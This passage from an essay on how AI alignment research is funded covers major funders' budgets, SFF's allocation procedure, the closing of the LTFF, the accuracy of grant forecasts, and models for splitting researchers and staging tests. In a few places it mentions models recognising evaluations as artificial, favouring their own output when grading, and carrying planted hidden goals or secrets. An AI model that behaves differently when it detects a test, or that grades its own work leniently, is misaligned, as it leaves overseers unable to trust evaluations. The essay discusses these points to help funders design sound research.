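| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Mostly its own research, plus some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | No way to apply for AI safety money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Its own research, on behalf of large donors |
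| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100m | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45m | Open applications |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No open applications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Occasional calls for proposals |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Open applications |

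Coefficient accounts for about 54% of the 2026 total, down from roughly 70% in 2025. Funding is about as concentrated as it would be with three equal funders. These figures are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. They also include policy work and training programmes, so technical alignment research gets only part of the total. Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

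An unknown researcher with an odd idea can apply for only a small part of this money. The funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient's open calls add to that, but its own staff initiate most of its grants.

Governments and AI companies fund some outside research too. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences among the project's backers, but nobody has published how much each contributed. AI companies also set up a joint AI Safety Fund in 2023 with help from several philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts that fund at over $10 million. This is about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year, and Manifund thinks the fund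 is winding down.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could eventually matter much more. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes protection against biological and cyber attacks as well as model safety. By November it had not published a list of the grants. AI companies also employ many alignment researchers, whose agendas depend on what the companies want.

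### How they choose

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. It called this hits-based giving, because a few enormous successes would make up for many failures. Coefficient Giving still endorses the approach, and argues that an idea with strong evidence and expert consensus behind it probably has funding already, so the best remaining opportunities are often unconventional. This is a good reason to read unconventional proposals, though a proposal may also lack funding because it is bad.

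Coefficient's grantmakers have a lot of freedom, since a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker leading the investigation. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, is setting up to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first talking with him. ARPA-E gives its staff similar freedom, in that one informed director can overrule the reviewers. This freedom helps an unpopular agenda if the grantmaker considering it likes it.

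Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is the main limit on its work. An unfamiliar agenda presumably takes longer to judge than the renewal of a successful grant, so a busy grantmaker has a reason to put it off. Coefficient's grants may also have been less varied than its philosophy suggests. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* repeats a LessWrong count that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do. The count is second-hand and covers only one year, and the $28 million is far below the $168 million that Coefficient reports for a broader category.

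The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a procedure designed for recommenders who disagree. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each extra dollar would do (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A program then goes round the recommenders, each time giving some money to the applicant for whom that recommender's curves show the next dollar doing the most good. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves. The donor draws similar curves for how far to trust each recommender, and can change the final sums.

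Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each to give. One rates project A at 10 and the others rate it at 0, while all three rate project B at 4. B has the higher average, 4 to 3.3, so if projects are ranked by average, B might get all the money. If each recommender instead gives their share to the project they rated highest, A gets $100,000 and B gets $200,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows this effect. The process included a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of everyone's. It allocated nothing to MIRI, the institute that had given up on its own technical agenda. But three recommenders on the fund's "Freedom Track" gave MIRI $1.56 million, and six on the main track gave it $46,000. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, was more of a consensus choice and got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average.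 Most of MIRI's money was a pledge to match outside donations, so the amount it would receive depended partly on other donors.

This is close to a golden ticket with a budget. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, a lone supporter's high score predicted citations no better than a lottery did. SFF's recommenders have to compare all the applicants and spend a limited sum, which may make their enthusiasm more informative than a score. Since 2025, SFF has recorded which grants it would have made by averaging its recommenders' judgments, so it could test this by comparing the results of grants that depended on one or two recommenders with those of consensus grants.

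SFF also lets about 40 people make fast "speculation grants" without waiting for a round. Each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000.

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was the obvious place to seek money for small, speculative projects. It made more than 820 grants from 2017, totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $42,000. Most of its managers did other work in the field and judged grants part-time. In *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal for donations, the fund argued that many other funders kept to narrow, established research areas or avoided anything controversial.

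The LTFF announced in August 2026 that it was closing. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), written by the fund's outgoing manager, explains that some of the most exciting grants were also the most legally awkward, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies. Over time, the manager had begun to avoid proposals that would cause trouble for the fund's parent organisation. This bias is separate from reviewers' opinions of an idea, so an unpopular researcher without a university post can lose out because of the paperwork.

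The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to make up for the rest. Manifund expects it to give about $4 million in 2026, or 0.2% of the total.

### How accurate they have been

Open Philanthropy's staff often attached forecasts to their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed the 743 forecasts that staff had marked true or false by then, which covered all the organisation's causes, from farm animals to AI.

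The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts would score 0, and forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25. The staff scored 0.217.

That is only slightly better than chance, but the staff's probabilities were mostly well calibrated. Events they rated at around 60% happened about 60% of the time. They were bad at *resolution*, which means giving clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. They scored 0.037, and the best possible score was 0.25. Prieto notes that they typically spent seconds or minutes on a forecast, so they could perhaps do better with more effort.

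Of the eight events that staff considered more than 90% likely, only slightly more than half happened. Events they rated at 10% or below, with an average forecast of 6%, happened 12% of the time. The samples are small enough that luck could explain the difference. Still, when a funder gives an agenda a 5% chance of success, the true chance could be nearer 10%.

The staff also scored their own forecasts, and had not yet scored many that were due. Most of the forecasts were about things like hiring, and about half covered two years or less. One gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work was very good after two years. That standard is circular for an unpopular agenda, because the trusted expert may well belong to the majority that doubts it.

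A fund's track record also depends on the people who made its decisions, so it doesn't carry over when they leave. The outgoing LTFF manager thinks the fund's results mostly reflected particular people's judgement. Giving What We Can, which assesses charitable funds, therefore does not apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund, as it explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

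SFF's 2026 round shows that a clever procedure can still go wrong. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators recommended did not go through. SFF had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million through its Freedom Track, but it recommended $31 million. Manifund also reports that Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and supplied $29 million of the round's $63 million.

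### What differs from ordinary science

The history of ulcer and mRNA research is an imperfect guide for alignment funders because their field differs from medicine in several ways. These differences don't all favour the same policy.

Neural network research could wait decades for faster hardware, but alignment research may have a deadline, because a method may be useless if it arrives after the systems it was meant for. Nobody knows when those systems will arrive. One team at Coefficient is planning for the possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, arrives within a few years. Coefficient's other teams hedge across longer periods.

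Because the field has no agreed test of success, funders also get less feedback on their choices, and a mistaken majority can last longer.

A failed alignment project can do harm as well as waste money. Research that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and so speed up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano's undated call for proposals, *AI alignment topics*, asked for work outside the usual research paradigms but limited it to "differential progress", which advances alignment more than it advances AI in general.

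The possibility of harm weakens the usual argument for making many risky bets. Suppose each of twenty projects has a 5% chance of a breakthrough and a 3% chance of seriously speeding up dangerous capabilities. If the projects are unrelated, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 64%, and the chance of at least one harmful result is 46%. A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested, but an alignment funder also risks causing this harm, and should examine the chance of harm as carefully as the chance of a breakthrough. The chance of harm is probably harder to estimate.

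There are also few funders, and they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five funders has a 60% chance of rejecting a particular good proposal. The chance that all five reject it is about 8% if they judge independently, but 60% if they all follow the same adviser.

Alignment funders are somewhere between these extremes. Moskovitz supports Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of SFF's procedure. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz were SFF recommenders in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons, which several LTFF managers have also joined. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's principal supporters. Funders that share people and grantees don't necessarily share errors, and SFF's recommenders clearly disagreed about MIRI. But a researcher whom these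 funders turn down has few other funders to apply to.

The newest difference is that AI models can now write code, run experiments and search the literature for far less than a researcher's salary. This makes it cheaper to check an old idea that people dropped without a thorough test, as interpretability researchers did with neurons.

AI labour helps less with finding a new direction. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas. A funder shouldn't let a model grade a test it ran, since models can favour their own output.

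If funders simply buy more AI research, they may get more of what the field already does. People still have to supply the unusual ideas, and AI models can help them find out quickly whether an idea is wrong.

### Deadlines and cheap labour in the allocation formula

The formula that Kitcher's model gave for dividing researchers between two agendas can show how much these differences matter. It was

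n1 − n2 = k × ln(credence in the favourite / credence in the other)

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of people on each agenda, and k describes how many an agenda can usefully absorb. The table below again uses credences of 0.5 and 0.1.

Suppose progress depends on total years of work, so that 100 people working for three years achieve as much as 30 people working for ten. If an agenda can absorb about 300 researcher-years, then

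k = 300 / (years left × productivity of each researcher)

with present productivity counted as 1. A near deadline raises k, because the favourite is still far from saturated when time runs out. Cheap labour lowers k, because the same people get through the favourite's useful work sooner.

| Situation | k | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, ten years | 30 | 74 to 26 |
| 100 researchers, five years | 60 | 98 to 2 |
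| 100 researchers, three years | 100 | 100 to 0 |
| 100 researchers, three years, twice as productive | 50 | 90 to 10 |
| 100 researchers, three years, ten times as productive | 10 | 58 to 42 |
| 300 researchers, three years | 100 | 230 to 70 |

With three years left and no help from AI, a funder should put none of the 100 people on the unpopular agenda. A funder who thinks three and ten years are equally likely should still put about 13 on it, because their work would be valuable if there turned out to be ten years.

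The last row matters most for a field whose funding is growing quickly. The formula keeps the difference in size between the two groups the same, whatever their total size. Once both agendas have researchers, funders should therefore split any additional researchers equally between them, even though one agenda is five times as likely to work. A funder whose budget triples shouldn't triple every grant. This assumes that more money can attract additional researchers of similar ability, which is doubtful in the short run.

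AI labour may also help the favourite more, since an established agenda has benchmarks and code for a model to work with. Suppose that, with three years left, models make researchers ten times as productive on the favourite but only twice as productive on its unpopular rival. The best split of 100 people then puts about 43 on the favourite and 57 on the rival, because each person on the favourite gets so much done. Smaller gains can reverse this result. If productivity doubles on the favourite and doesn't change on the rival, the best split keeps all 100 people on the favourite.

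The model leaves out work that has to happen in sequence. A theory that needs five discoveries, each building on the last, may take ten years however many people or models work on it. If only three years are left, a funder should reject such a theory for that reason alone.

### A staged bet at 5%

A funder doesn't have to settle the split in advance, because a small test can change the credences. For example, an agenda might have a 5% chance of working and face a test that it would pass 80% of the time if it can work and 20% if it can't. These figures are invented but plausible for a decent early experiment.

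Of 1,000 such agendas, 50 can work, and 40 of those pass the test. Another 190 pass from the 950 that can't work. An agenda that passes therefore has a 40 in 230 chance of being workable, or about 17%. If those 230 take a second test of the same quality, 32 workable agendas and 38 others pass, and the chance rises to 32 in 70, or about 46%.

Bayes' rule gives the same figures. Each pass multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, so odds of 1:19 become 4:19 after one pass and 16:19 after two. If an agenda fails the first test, its probability drops to about 1.3%.

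Suppose the first test costs $200,000, the second $1 million and the full agenda $20 million.

| Policy | Average cost per agenda considered | Chance of fully funding a workable agenda | Cost per workable agenda funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $20m | 5% | $400m |
| One test | $4.8m | 4% | $120m |
| Two tests | $1.8m | 3.2% | $57m |

Testing makes the money seven times as effective, but 18 of the 50 workable agendas fail one of the tests and never get full funding.

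Tests matter even more when time is short. In the earlier example, 100 researchers have three years left and at most one of two directions can work, with a credence of 50% in the favourite and 5% in the rival. The rival should get no researchers at first. If it passes one test, its credence rises to 17%, the favourite's falls to 43%, and the best split gives the rival about four researchers. If it passes a second, it leads by 46% to 29% and should get nearly three-quarters of the researchers. The tests have to be quick, because two year-long tests would use up two of the three years.

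A second pass raises credence to 46% only if the tests are independent, so that an unworkable agenda that passed the first is no more likely than any other unworkable agenda to pass the second. Suppose that half the time the second test repeats the first one's result because both share a weakness. A workable agenda that has passed once will then pass again 90% of the time, and an unworkable one 60% of the time. The second pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance that the agenda is workable to 24%. The cost per workable agenda funded rises from $57 million to $95 million. If the second test always repeats the first, the chance stays at 17%.

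This is a serious problem for alignment because two experiments on the same small model share its peculiarities, and a model that recognises one test as artificial may recognise the next. Another test like the burglar story would add much less evidence about AE Studio's self-other overlap than a sceptical group's trial on models trained to keep secrets.

Some agendas may have no informative test, because their supporters care only about systems far more capable than today's. If agendas pass a test 80% of the time whether or not they can work, a pass leaves the funder's credence at 5% and the money spent on the test is wasted. The funder then has to decide on that credence alone, and spending $20 million for a 5% chance of success makes sense only if success is worth more than $400 million. Preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth that, but supporters of any agenda can make the same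 argument, so it doesn't help the funder choose among them.

Paying someone to invent a test may be a better use of the money. In this example, two good tests save more than $340 million for each workable agenda funded, provided enough agendas can use them. If nobody can invent one, a grant for two or three people can keep work on the agenda going until the situation changes, as CIFAR's funding did for neural networks.

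A funder can also check how easily a bad idea could pass the test used to judge it. For instance, researchers should try a method for finding hidden goals on ordinary models as well as on models they have given a hidden goal. If the method reports hidden goals in both, finding the planted ones is very little evidence that it works.

### Questions to ask of a proposal

The evidence supports some questions much better than others.

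| Question | Why ask it | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Has a competent reviewer found a specific error? | Reviewers at a large AI conference identified weak papers better than strong ones | Fairly far, if the error affects the whole idea |
| Does the main objection apply to every version of the idea, or only to the current one? | Single-layer perceptrons, the wrong ulcer bacteria and unmodified mRNA all failed before a later version worked | Moderately, because supporters of bad ideas also promise a better version |
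| What did the group change after its last failure, and what result would show that the change worked? | Karikó and Weissman changed the part of the molecule that caused inflammation, while Cyc's forecasts kept moving | Moderately, since it rests on seven famous cases |
| Did people try the idea and drop it, or never try it? | Career incentives keep people away from good ideas as well as bad ones | As a reason to look closer, not as a reason to fund |
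| What is the cheapest test that a bad idea would probably fail? | A silver stain could have revived the ulcer theory decades earlier | Far, when such a test exists |
| What outside the idea is missing, and when might it arrive? | Neural networks needed a training method and then faster processors | Moderately, if there is a trend to extrapolate |
| What would one more researcher add here, compared with the leading agenda? | Kitcher's model, in which saturation matters at least as much as credence | For the direction of a decision, not for exact numbers |
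| Could the work speed up dangerous capabilities, even if it fails? | Christiano's condition of differential progress | As a reason for caution, since nobody can measure it well |

Asking what an abandoned research agenda lacked has recently become more useful. A lack of labour once held back formal verification, and AI has removed much of that obstacle for ordinary software. A funder could review other abandoned agendas and ask which stopped because the work was too tedious rather than impossible.

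The table leaves out ridicule, long persistence, eminent supporters and high novelty scores because none of them is good evidence that an unpopular idea will work.

Funders can't combine the answers by multiplying eight likelihood ratios, because the answers overlap heavily. For example, a group with a cheap, decisive test can usually also say clearly what would show that its latest change worked. Two or three good answers might justify funding a first test, but not spending $20 million.

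### Concentrating or spreading

The first reason to concentrate on the leading agendas is that time may be short. If powerful AI arrives within three years, the favourite in the example is far from saturated, and moving anyone away from it lowers the chance of success. Researchers on the leading agendas also work on the models that companies are deploying, so a modest improvement can be in use within months. Shah argues that many modest improvements add up, but this depends on people making them.

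Small grants may also be worthless if an agenda needs a critical mass of researchers, as on Kitcher's S-shaped curve. One $160 million grant to a strong team could then do more than 800 grants of $200,000. Coefficient Giving says there are already more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, an unpopular agenda takes researchers away from other useful work. Most contrarian bets are also wrong, and each carries some risk of speeding up AI capabilities.

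One reason to spread funding across agendas is that nobody knows much about which will work. An estimate that an agenda has a 5% chance of success comes from people whose forecasts of much simpler matters were only slightly better than chance. The leading agendas may also fail together if they all rely on tests that a capable model can recognise, in which case funding five of them may offer little more protection than funding one. An agenda that most experts doubt could still work when the others fail if it doesn't depend on those tests, which makes it worth more than its own chance of success suggests.

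A funder's budget also affects whether it should back a long shot. When Open Philanthropy had little to spend on alignment, funding a long shot meant giving less to something better. With $1 billion a year, the best agendas may run out of good ways to use more before the funder runs out of money. The larger budget doesn't make an unpopular idea more likely to be right, but testing one now takes less money away from better work.

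Both cases are compatible with a programme of cheap tests. Suppose a funder finds 50 agendas as promising as the one in the example and pays for the first test of each, for $10 million in total. About 11 or 12 pass, and a second test of those costs another $11.5 million. Three or four pass again, of which one or two can work. The whole search costs about 2% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, so nearly all of the budget is left for the leading agendas.

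Finding 50 agendas that each have a 5% chance of working may be impossible. If the true figure is 1%, the same search will probably find nothing, since the expected number of workable agendas left at the end is about 0.3. Grantmakers, who are already short of time, would also have to investigate all 50. A funder could delegate this to people like SFF's speculation grantors, who have their own budgets and don't need to agree with one another, or draw lots among the proposals in which nobody has found a specific error.
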